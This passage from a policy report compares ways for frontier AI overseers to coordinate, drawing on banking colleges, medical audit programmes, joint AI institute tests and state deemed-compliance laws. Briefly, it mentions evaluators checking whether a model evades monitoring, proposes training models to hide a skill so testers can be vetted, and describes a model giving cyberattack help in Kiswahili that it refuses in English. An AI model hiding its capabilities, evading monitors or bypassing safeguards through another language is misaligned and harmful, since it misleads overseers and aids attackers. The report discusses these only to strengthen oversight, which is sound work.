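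Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that Bloomberg reported within three days that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. The new body would answer to the SEC because the SEC already has statutory power to oversee organisations of this kind (Fortune, 2026). The SEC has experience with such oversight but no particular expertise in biological weapons. Hassabis would have federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security. He doesn't say what authority the states would keep, or whether the 30-day review would replace the one under Executive Order 14409 or follow it. If it followed, a model could face 60 days of review before release.

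OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI (now called CAISSI) to lead in the United States. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) argues that states should stick to safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts. California, New York and Illinois would then keep most of the documents they collect. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's June blueprint would go further and have Congress adopt the states' rules, then displace the state versions.

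Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that his proposal is modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that company executives had already discussed the idea with heads of government at the G7 summit. Such a forum might guarantee AISI a place. But if American-led rules determined who got the technology, Britain might find it harder to publish findings that embarrassed an American company.

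| Proposed lead | Power over a release | What other overseers would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency like the FAA | Block or reverse it, perhaps only through a court | States keep everything outside the functions that a strong federal law covers |
| Industry-funded body like FINRA | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market | Federal agencies share national security tests; the states' role is open |
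| Stronger CAISSI | A compulsory test, but no veto | States keep frameworks, incident reports and audits until Congress displaces them |
| International forum | Access to technology depends on following the rules | Largely open |

Congress has enacted none of these. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House draft would put existing federal programmes into law and displace state AI laws for three years. Khan warns that Congress could displace state laws that already work before the federal tests exist, leaving developers with no effective overseer in the meantime. In any such plan, Congress could avoid this gap by having each state duty lapse only when the federal lead certifies that its replacement is running.

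All three executives run companies that the new lead would supervise, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that critics fear the rules would entrench the largest developers. Brookings calls the companies' offer of a common standards body self-serving but says democratic governments could still use it. That seems right, and the proposals are more useful as a list of options than as evidence of which would work.

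### Do companies end up with the softest lead?

If a company can influence which authority leads, it may choose the one that will cause it the least trouble. This is a serious problem only if some authorities are more lenient than others, and companies can and do choose between them for that reason.

The best evidence on the first point comes from American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studies state-chartered banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate the bank on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail). Because the turns follow a set schedule, the paper can compare the same bank under each supervisor. Comparing different banks under state and federal supervision would be misleading, because weaker banks might prefer one or the other.

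Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. When federal supervisors were in charge, the same banks reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their risks.

The leniency also seems to have affected how banks fared. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because states differ in many other ways that could cause banks to fail.

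The researchers found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained a little of the gap. A lead supervisor can therefore be lenient without being corrupt. An American lead might worry about slowing down companies that compete with China, and a British lead might worry about losing access to those companies' models.

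The study does not show that companies seek out soft supervisors, because the banks couldn't choose whose turn it was. But companies can sometimes choose their supervisor. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its type of banking licence and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many people considered lenient and which Congress abolished after the financial crisis. One case doesn't establish how common such moves are, and companies can have reasons to move other than lenient supervision.

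Ireland illustrates the difficulty. Many technology companies had already put their European headquarters there before the GDPR existed, partly because of low taxes and an English-speaking workforce, so their presence isn't evidence that they wanted a soft privacy regulator. Still, opening an Irish office can change who supervises a company. When Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead supervisor. After OpenAI opened an office in Ireland, which it had ordinary business reasons to do, the Irish commission became its lead and the Italian authority sent the commission the file.

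The fear is therefore much more reasonable where a company can choose its lead. Under the AI Act, a developer has no choice. Developers have the most choice over private evaluators. To address the risk of "evaluator shopping", Anthropic's plan would have government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

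AI overseers could also take turns, as the bank supervisors do, but they could tell whether one of them was consistently more lenient only if both tested the same model with the same settings. A bank changes fairly little in 18 months, whereas two overseers that took turns with successive AI models could mistake a change in the model for a difference in leniency. It would be better for both to grade the same evidence file once a year without seeing each other's grades.

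### If the lead is captured, overloaded or wrong

#### Capture

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Companies have more reason to try to capture a lead supervisor because they need to win over only one body. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding for the body he proposes, and developers to help design its first tests. Khan raises a similar concern about OpenAI's plan, under which the federal centre would develop its methods with the companies it would evaluate.

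A fixed levy would help with funding, since a developer could not reduce its payment after a bad result. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the watchdog's board. He also wants the watchdog to eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

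Politicians can capture a lead too. This is a particular worry with CAISSI because the White House reportedly asked CAISSI officials to answer informally to a White House office. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Anthropic suggests limiting the agency's discretion by letting it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator with too little access. The agency could also be required to persuade a court before punishing anyone. Those limits would make favouritism harder but would also stop the agency from acting on a danger that only its own staff had noticed.

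*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that giving officials wide discretion and limited accountability is risky, but argues that frontier AI justifies the risk because no other form of regulation would work. If so, a lead supervisor should at least publish its reasons when it closes a case. The other overseers could then see whether it treated two developers differently on similar evidence.

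#### Bottlenecks

Suppose five developers each release three frontier models a year, and the lead supervisor has one team that takes 30 days to test each model. The team can test about 12 models a year, but 15 arrive. If no model can go on sale without a test, the backlog grows by about three models a year. A second team would raise capacity to about 24, which leaves some room for models that arrive at the same time.

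A deadline alone doesn't solve this. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the federal centre missed the deadline, so in this example about three models a year would be released untested. Developers would also gain from answering the centre's questions slowly. If a missed deadline instead blocked the release, an underfunded lead supervisor could delay a safe model for months.

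The best remedy for delay by the lead supervisor is to name a deputy in advance. If the lead runs late, it hands the file to the deputy, which can question the developer directly and has a short fixed period to finish. Time spent waiting for the developer's answers should not count toward the deadline. The lead also needs enough staff. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts to do its work in a reasonable time, but they are not binding.

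#### The missing second opinion

If one lead does all the testing, a danger it misses may go unnoticed. The other overseers should keep the right to run their own test of a model near a dangerous threshold, without the lead's permission. Each might be limited to one such test per developer per year, to avoid bringing back all the duplication. They should also receive the lead's raw results, not just its conclusions. If AISI could read the transcripts behind a reassuring American test, it might notice where the elicitation had been weak and focus its own test there.

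## Running a college of supervisors and joint tests

A lead supervisor could save a developer the most work, but the AI overseers answer to different governments and may never accept one lead. A college of supervisors requires less of them because each authority keeps its own powers. It is a standing group of the authorities that oversee one company, and its members plan, share information and sometimes test together. Bank supervisors have run colleges for years, and government AI institutes have tested models together since 2024.

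### How a banking college works

A large international bank has a home supervisor in its parent company's country and host supervisors in the other countries where it operates. The home supervisor oversees the whole group, and each host oversees the part in its own country. A host may know that a local subsidiary is lending recklessly, while the home supervisor knows that the parent is running short of the cash the subsidiary depends on. They can understand the danger only by sharing this information.

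The Basel Committee, an international body that sets standards for bank supervision, explains how to run a college in its *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014). The home supervisor designs the college, plans its work and sends out agendas and action points. Many colleges are split into a small core, sometimes of only two supervisors, and a wider "universal" college. The core may see a bank's detailed plans for capital and cash, while the wider group hears mainly about its general risks. The committee's reason for this split is that members of a large college may share less with each other. The home supervisor chooses the members, but should explain its reasons to any host supervisor it leaves out.

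The members usually sign memoranda of understanding, often in pairs, though these may not be legally binding. The memoranda cover what information the members will exchange, how they will help with each other's inspections, and how they will protect secrets. A supervisor that receives confidential information may use it only for supervision. It must ask the supervisor that supplied the information before passing it on, and warn that supervisor if it is legally required to disclose anything.

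The home supervisor also coordinates the college's requests to the bank, so that the bank does not receive the same requests from every country. The members agree on a work plan and may divide up the tasks. A college generally has no power to make decisions, so each member remains responsible for its own. In the EU, however, colleges make joint decisions on matters such as how much capital a bank must hold.

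For a joint risk assessment, the home supervisor typically shares its view of the whole group, asks each host to assess the local part, and then revises its view. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) adds some questions for members to settle beforehand, such as who will choose the topics and whether the bank will see the result. Some members also inspect the bank together.

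Each of the largest banks also has a crisis management group, which plans for the bank's possible failure and takes over from the college if the bank may not survive. The committee admits that it isn't always clear when this handover should happen.

### Colleges in the 2008 crisis

Many colleges became formal bodies only in the few years before the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) examined how the authorities dealt with four failing firms and found that long-standing contacts between supervisors often made little difference.

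Fortis, a Belgian and Dutch group, ran out of short-term funding in September 2008. The two countries' supervisors had exchanged information about it for years, but they interpreted the situation differently and disagreed about how urgent it was. The group was split along national lines. The Dutch government bought the main Dutch businesses, and Belgium took over the Belgian bank and arranged to sell most of it to a French one.

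Kaupthing, an Icelandic bank, operated in 13 jurisdictions. On 8 October 2008, the Icelandic supervisor claimed that Kaupthing would give its German branch enough cash to cover all deposits. The next day, the Icelandic supervisor took control of Kaupthing, and the German supervisor froze the branch's payments. The Icelandic officials may not have known their assurance was wrong, but a home supervisor has a strong reason to play down bad news, because frightened depositors can destroy a weak bank in days. Supervisors elsewhere in Europe were also often unwilling to discuss their own banks' weaknesses frankly and early, and supervisors in the host countries had no effective way to challenge them.

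National interest was the other recurring cause of failure. The Basel Committee concluded that national interest was the most likely influence on decisions in a crisis, particularly if countries had not agreed beforehand how to share the losses. Supervisors answer to their own country's taxpayers and depositors. *Cross-border banking supervision* (D'Hulster, 2012) found that supervisors ignored how their decisions affected financial stability in other countries.

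Some statistical evidence supports this too. Beck (2025) describes research that used the price of insurance against a bank's default to judge how late its supervisor stepped in. Supervisors tended to act later when more of the bank's depositors and assets were abroad and more of its shareholders were at home. Shareholders gain most if a weak bank keeps going, while depositors and borrowers bear much of the cost if it fails.

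Dexia, a bank with large operations in Belgium and France, fared better. Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee its borrowing, with Belgium covering 60.5%, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%, roughly in line with their investors' shares in the bank. Public bodies already owned part of Dexia, which probably made agreement easier. Still, the case suggests that countries can cooperate in a crisis if each knows its own share of the burden.

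Later reforms helped, but hosts still do less than they could. In the survey behind the Basel Committee's 2017 report, most host supervisors rated their own part in colleges' crisis discussions as "limited contribution" or "no contribution". Home supervisors rated the colleges more highly than hosts did. Staff shortages on both sides and legal limits on sharing information, some real and some only perceived, hindered the colleges' work.

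Supervisors in small countries can depend on a company's home supervisor far more than it depends on them. Beck notes that in 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit had 24% of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but only 0.4% of its balance sheet was there. A country whose hospitals all used the same American AI model could be in a similar position if it provided a tiny share of the developer's revenue. The Vienna Initiative, a forum on banking in emerging Europe, observed that some affected countries may not be in the college at all.

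### Joint tests of AI models

Two governments first jointly tested unreleased frontier models in 2024. The American and British AI safety institutes, as both were then called, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development. The institutes published one report for each model but described their own tests and results separately, so readers could see which institute had found what.

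A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It has published three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) analyses them member by member.

| Exercise | Led by | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
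| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on three standard tests, one of them in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan on languages, UK on cyber | Safety of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts; cyber skills |
| July 2025 | Singapore on data leaks and fraud, UK on cyber | AI agents, in several languages |

#### Getting the same result from the same test

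The institutes wanted to know whether different teams running the same test would get the same result. The pilot in November 2024 showed that small differences in method could change a score, and so could the techniques companies use to run a model more cheaply.

In the later exercises, much of the uncertainty came from the scoring. Another AI model graded the answers and people checked its grades. In February 2025, people disagreed with the model's grades more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In July, when the tests involved agents, they disagreed 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the grading. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the most disagreement in most kinds of risk. Two institutes could therefore report quite different rates of harmful behaviour from identical transcripts.

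Some members deliberately changed one condition at a time. In the July exercise, South Korea varied the model size and the randomness of the answers, and France varied the grading model's instructions. A group can use such tests to learn which settings its members have to match and which they can safely ignore.

#### Who designed the tests and who only took part

Adan and colleagues coded 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it joined. They noted whether the institute designed any of the tests and whether it ran the models. There would be 30 records, but the United States did not take part in the third exercise.

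| Role | Records |
|---|---|
| Led the exercise or part of it | 8 |
| Ran models without leading | 5 |
| Contributed without running models | 9 |
| Not documented | 7 |

All seven undocumented records come from the pilot, whose report names only the three leaders. In the other exercises, the institutes that led also ran models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded runs either, so money can't be the whole explanation. The coding relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Some institutes may also have preferred a smaller role.

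A joint report with ten names on it may not have been checked by ten teams, which affects how much confidence it deserves. Four of the ten participants are on record as running models in February 2025, and six of nine in July. Members that only translated or annotated could spot a bad translation or a wrong grade, but they could not find out whether a different set-up would have got more out of the model.

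The absence of the United States, which would have been the tenth participant, also matters. The country helped lead the pilot, had only a small advisory role in the second exercise and took no part in the third. It is still a member of the network, but Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

#### The network's guidance on testing

In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and said they had refocused on the science of measurement. In July 2026 the network published a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. So that another team can repeat a test, the guide recommends keeping the full transcripts, a record of how the grading model scored them, and the exact version of the test code, in addition to the model version, settings and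 state of the safeguards that an evidence file already records. It also recommends noting how long the model could reason and which company ran it, because the same model can have different capabilities when run by different companies.

Evaluators should also tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise they may fit the prompts to those particular questions and overstate what the model can do. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result.

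It also distinguishes between scoring a model's answers and prompting the model to produce them. Institutes should always score answers the same way, but they need not always use the same prompts. Two institutes should use identical prompts if they want to check each other's work, but each should use whatever prompts work best if they want to know the most that a model can do. A college has to choose between these aims before testing starts, or its members will argue afterwards about differences in results that came from their own prompts.

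The guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, experts' judgements of a model's skills, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. It mostly leaves out agents too, though the network thinks many of the same practices apply to them. Much of what a college overseeing a frontier developer would need is therefore missing, and its members would have to write their own rules for the hardest tests.

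### Whether colleges only talk

A sceptic could fairly say that colleges let officials meet without committing to anything. Banking colleges mostly can't make decisions, their agreements may not bind anyone, and they did little to restrain governments in 2008. The AI institutes have even less authority. The dispute over AISI's access in 2026 showed that one government's request could easily interrupt cooperation that depended on goodwill.

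The evidence from banking is more encouraging in normal times. Beck reports that closer cooperation between supervisors is associated with safer banks, though only among smaller cross-border ones. The largest banks may escape some of the effect by moving risk elsewhere. When the supervisors of a bank's other operations began to cooperate, its subsidiaries in countries outside the arrangement tended to lend more and become riskier. These are statistical associations, but they suggest that cooperation changes what banks do. An AI developer might react similarly by launching its riskier features first in countries whose overseers had not joined the college.

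Joint AI tests have also produced evidence that meetings alone could not. Without giving up any legal powers, the members measured how often automated grading goes wrong in languages that most developers rarely test, and Kenya added risks that the leading institutes had not covered.

Examples of a joint test delaying or changing a release are much harder to find. The network's first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they did not show whether a developer would give ten governments access to an unreleased model. American and British testers did get access to unreleased models in 2024, but only those two governments were involved. The sceptic is therefore right to doubt that joint tests change release decisions, but mostly wrong to doubt that they improve the evidence. Overseers should form a college to get better and more comparable evidence, but shouldn't expect the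 college to stop a government that thinks its own interests are at stake.

### A college for one AI developer

No such college exists yet. The overseers could set one up under existing law if they kept it to sharing evidence and testing together.

**Membership.** For an American developer, the core could be the AI Office, AISI and CAISSI, which can all run tests. The wider college would include officials from California, New York and Illinois, and institutes from other countries where many people use the developer's models. Core members would see full transcripts, and wider members would see the common answers and a summary of the findings. A small country that depends heavily on one model should be able to ask to see more. Contracted evaluators could attend to discuss tests they had run.

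In banking, the home supervisor runs the college. For most frontier developers, that would be CAISSI, whose independence and budget are in doubt. It would be better if the core members took turns as chair and every member could write to all the others directly, so that bad news would not have to pass through the home government first.

**A common question list.** Before each major release, every member sends its questions to the chair, who combines any that one answer would cover. Nobody can remove another member's question. The developer answers each question on the list once, from its evidence file, and sends the answer to every member entitled to see it. The states' limits on sharing don't prevent this, because the answers come directly from the developer. The AI Office can still make a formal request at any time, but it should check the list first.

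The developer signs one access agreement with all the core members. The agreement should give them the same build on the same day, a minimum testing period and a version without safeguards, and it should set agreed security rules. It should let the members discuss results with each other and state what each may publish. It should also require the developer, as far as the law allows, to tell every core member within one working day if a government asks it to delay or refuse access, which would make it much harder to exclude a member quietly.

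**Shared runs and separate conclusions.** One member runs a common test, and another repeats it on its own computers. Each core member receives both sets of transcripts and writes its conclusions before reading anyone else's. The common tests should take up less than half of the testing period, so that each team also has time for its own methods.

The college reports its members' conclusions side by side, without voting or giving the model a joint grade. Any member that disagrees explains what evidence would change its mind. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors might have noticed their disagreement about Fortis sooner if they had regularly compared written conclusions. The wider members should also see the dissents, since a summary that left them out would be falsely reassuring. Each authority then decides for itself how far to rely on another's findings.

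**Rules for an emergency.** These need to be in place before anything goes wrong:

1. The developer reports a serious incident to all the core members at the same time.
2. Any member, including one in the wider college, can call a meeting within 24 hours.
3. One member questions the developer's engineers on behalf of the rest, and shares the answers in full.
4. A member that has relevant information it can't share tells the others that the information exists.
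5. Any authority can act without the college's permission, but gives the others notice if it can.

The members should also agree beforehand who will examine the logs, who will warn hospitals and banks, and who will pay for urgent tests. The division of the Dexia costs worked partly because each government could see why its share was reasonable. An annual exercise would reveal out-of-date phone numbers and people who lack permission to speak to each other.

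### One release, step by step

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model on 25 October 2027. It tells the college at the end of August, and the three core members send 70 questions between them. The chair finds that 25 repeat others, which leaves 45 for the developer to answer.

On Monday 13 September, the AI Office, AISI and CAISSI receive the same build of the model. They have until Friday 8 October to test it, which is the full twenty business days under the EU code. AISI runs a common test of 100 network intrusion tasks, and the AI Office repeats it. The model completes 41 tasks for AISI and 55 for the AI Office.

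The teams compare the results task by task. The model succeeded on 18 tasks only in the AI Office's test and on four only in AISI's. As a rough rule, if chance were the only cause, these two numbers would rarely differ by more than twice the square root of their sum, which here is 2 × √22, or about 9. They differ by 14, so the teams look for another cause. They find in the logs that the AI Office allowed the model to reason for longer before each step. AISI repeats its test with the same setting, and the model completes 54 tasks. The college records all three scores with their settings.

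Each team spends the remaining weeks on its own work. AISI has security experts use the model, CAISSI tests the model's knowledge of biology, and the AI Office checks whether it tries to evade monitoring. The members then write their conclusions about the cyber results. AISI and the AI Office think the model has crossed the developer's second tier for cyber offence. CAISSI disagrees because some of the tasks resemble published exercises that the model may have seen in training. It says a good score on unpublished tasks would change its mind.

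The model completes 11 of AISI's 20 such tasks. That is 55%, the same rate as before, but with so few tasks the true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower. CAISSI keeps its dissent, and the report includes it. The developer decides to treat the model as having crossed the tier, strengthens the safeguards, and gives the three teams the new build for a short retest. It releases the model on time.

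Ten days later, Kenya's institute, a member of the wider college, finds that the model will explain in Kiswahili how to carry out a cyberattack that it refuses to discuss in English. The institute calls a meeting for the next morning and sends its transcripts to every member. AISI confirms the flaw within hours, and the AI Office asks the developer which other languages are affected. The developer finds the same weakness in Telugu and Hindi, restricts answers about cyberattacks in all three languages that evening, and sends every member the same account of what went wrong.

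## Relying on another overseer's findings

In the hypothetical release above, the three core members of the college shared their test results but wrote separate conclusions. An overseer can save more work by using another's findings in place of some of its own tests or paperwork. The more it replaces, the more it depends on the other overseer's methods and honesty.

### From reading a report to accepting it

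Suppose AISI has tested how well a model can attack computer networks, and the AI Office is deciding whether to run a similar test. The AI Office could use AISI's report only to choose better questions. It could also rely on the report, using AISI's finding as evidence while making its own decision. Under mutual recognition, the two bodies would agree in advance to accept each other's results from a certain kind of test without checking each one. Under deemed compliance, which goes furthest, a law treats a developer that meets one regime's requirements as meeting another's.

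| Degree | What it saves | What the overseer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Some planning time and a few repeated questions | Nothing |
| Reliance | All or part of a test | The choice of tasks and methods |
| Mutual recognition | The test and most of the checking | The habit of questioning routine results |
| Deemed compliance | A second set of duties and filings | The power to insist on its own requirements |

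An overseer that relies on another's test also inherits any mistakes in it. In the earlier example, a second independent team cut the chance of missing a danger from 30% to 9%. If the AI Office accepts AISI's result instead of testing the model itself, that chance stays at 30%. Relying on another overseer therefore works better for documents and low-risk tests than for tests of a model near a dangerous threshold.

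It is also much easier to stop relying on a report than to undo deemed compliance. The AI Office could decide at any time that AISI's cyber tests were too weak and run its own, whereas a state might have to change its law.

### How medical regulators share audits and inspections

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer undergo one audit that regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use. It works in four steps:

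1. **The regulators check the auditors.** The auditors work for private organisations that the manufacturers pay. Before the regulators accept an organisation's work, they examine its procedures and watch its staff audit factories.
2. **The auditors check the manufacturer.** They compare its quality system with an international standard and with the extra rules of each country where it sells its devices.
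3. **They grade each failure from 1 to 5.** A repeated failure scores higher than a first one, and the grade rises if the manufacturer has released faulty devices.
4. **Each regulator decides what to do.** The auditors send all of them the same report, and must warn them within five working days about the most serious failures.

Since 2019, Canada has required the audits for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts them in place of its routine inspections but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem.

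The regulators built trust in the programme through a pilot from 2014 to 2016. It mainly tested whether private auditors could follow a common method and write reports that every regulator could use, and it couldn't show whether devices became safer.

The EU and the US have a mutual recognition agreement on inspections of drug factories. They first signed one in 1998, but it never fully took effect because the two sides did not finish assessing each other's inspectors. They made more progress after 2014, when FDA staff began observing the EU's own audits of its national inspectorates. The FDA also reviewed each country's laws, training records, conflict-of-interest rules and sample inspection reports. It recognised eight EU countries in November 2017 and all 28 by July 2019.

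The agreement covers only inspections, so each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Each can also inspect a factory in the other's territory if it has a reason to. Here too, the assessments measured whether the inspectors were competent. Defects that a second inspector would have found are much harder to count than the inspections that the agreement makes unnecessary.

AI overseers could do as these regulators did and assess the people doing the work before trusting their results. AISI and the AI Office could watch each other run a test and exchange a sample of transcripts. Each could also train a small model to hide a skill and see whether the other's team finds it. Finding the skill in nine out of ten such models would be a better reason to trust a team than its members' credentials.

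*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found most better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or verification. Few countries are therefore ready for mutual recognition, and one-way reliance is more realistic for most pairs. AI models also change faster than factories, so even a trusted team's result may go out of date within weeks.

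### State laws that accept a federal standard

California, New York and Illinois have each written a form of deemed compliance into their frontier AI laws. A developer will be able to follow a federal standard in place of some state duties, in four steps:

1. **Designation.** A state agency names a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the conditions in the state's law.
2. **Declaration.** The developer tells the agency that it intends to comply by following that standard.
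3. **Compliance or breach.** The state treats the developer as complying to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it also violates state law.
4. **Exit.** The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state's own rules.

The third step could impose a stricter requirement on a developer that chose this route to make compliance easier. Suppose a federal standard required incident reports within 48 hours, and a developer that had opted in reported after 60. It would have violated New York law by missing the federal deadline, even though it met New York's ordinary 72-hour deadline.

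| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Required, on the agency's website |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |
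| Copies of federal incident reports | Not required | Sent to the state at the same time | Not required |

The federal standard must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. In the California Legislature's text, deemed compliance applies only to the section on incident reports, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports. The New York State Senate's text has the same limit.

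New York's requirement for copies matters because it can help state officials detect breaches. California could penalise a developer for breaching a federal reporting rule, but its officials might never learn about the breach if the developer reported only to Washington. Illinois could have the same problem.

New York may also add to its rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. Under the law, the office may consider additional reporting requirements, such as for information after an incident. Deemed compliance covers only the original duty to report incidents, so a developer that followed a federal standard would probably have to meet any new requirements separately.

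#### How far the Illinois clause reaches

Law firms describe the Illinois clause in different ways. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) presents it as a way to satisfy the state's framework, audit and incident reporting duties. Wilson Sonsini (2026) emphasises that, to qualify, a federal standard must match the state's duties on risk assessment and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine also treats audits as an extra condition.

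These readings partly answer different questions. The Illinois statute first sets conditions that a federal standard must meet, including audits. A developer that follows such a standard "shall be deemed in compliance with this Act". The equivalent clauses in California and New York name a particular section or subdivision instead of the whole act. On its plain wording, the Illinois clause therefore has stricter conditions than the other two and a broader effect.

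The exemption applies "to the extent that" the developer meets the federal standard, which leaves unclear whether it reaches subjects the standard doesn't cover. The wording does not expressly exclude them, but a court could read it that way, since legislators probably did not mean a federal rule on audits to replace protection for whistleblowers. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers the annual disclosure statement and fee, because the section that requires them allows only the exceptions it states. A cautious developer would keep meeting any duty that the federal standard doesn't mention.

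To meet the audit condition, a federal standard must require audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. Illinois's audit checks compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit might therefore fail the condition.

Illinois's statute is unclear about what happens if Congress later weakens the standard. California and New York must revoke the designation, which ends deemed compliance. Illinois must update its guidance, but its law mentions only the developer's withdrawal as ending the arrangement. The agency could argue that a developer can't rely on a standard that is no longer designated, but saying so in the original designation would be safer.

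These clauses mostly prepare for future federal rules. Morrison Foerster noted in September 2026 that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Executive Order 14409 would not meet the Illinois conditions because it sets up a voluntary review and does not require independent audits. The firm thinks the clauses may already help the states defend their laws in court. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress did not say so, and a state law that makes room for federal rules is less likely to conflict with them.

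None of the three clauses allows a developer to comply by following another state's law or the EU code. A developer that has filed an incident report in New York must still file one in California.

### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI had asked California for something much broader in August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the company's chief global affairs officer asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and was working with CAISI, so it stood to benefit.

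nomadsvagabonds (2025), in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, objected that this would substitute other regimes for California's law while calling the result harmonisation. Harmonisation means using the same definitions and forms while each government keeps its own power to enforce. If California had accepted the proposal, it would have given up that power in return for a signature.

The essay also argued that neither alternative duplicated SB 53. Under the EU code, developers mostly send information to regulators, whereas California wanted them to publish their safety protocols. CAISI's agreements were voluntary, focused on national security, and might produce classified results that Californians would never see.

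OpenAI's best argument, made by Lehane, was that national bodies can run tests that need secret information or national security specialists, and a state can't. The essay conceded that California should not run its own tests against classified biological threats. This is a reason for California to rely on CAISI's test results, but it doesn't explain why a developer should stop publishing its safety framework or reporting incidents to the state, since officials can read both without access to secret information.

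Another reply is that the EU's AI Act is binding even though the code is voluntary. That reply is stronger now because the Commission has been able to fine signatories that break the Act since August 2026. California would still have depended on officials in Brussels to enforce the Act, and they have no duty to protect Californians in particular. The other half of the proposal now looks worse because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations.

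California enacted SB 53 the following month with the narrow federal clause described above. Under that clause, a developer gets no credit for signing a commitment and must meet a standard at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. OpenAI's later framework uses common terms for California and the EU, which shows that a developer can reduce some duplication without asking either government to give up its rules.

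An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, went further than the letter. As introduced, it would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU code or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. The bill would also have accepted compliance with another state's similar framework. The law that Illinois passed in July 2026 contains none of these provisions.

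### California's laws on AI auditors

California dealt with a related question on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills about the people who audit AI systems.

SB 813 originally offered developers much more protection. In the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a private body chosen by the attorney general could certify an AI model, and that one certification would have made the developer immune in every state court from civil claims for harm the model caused.

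The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the immunity. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a way to designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, by 1 January 2028. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is reliance in the sense used here, because a court can use the audit as evidence and still decide for itself.

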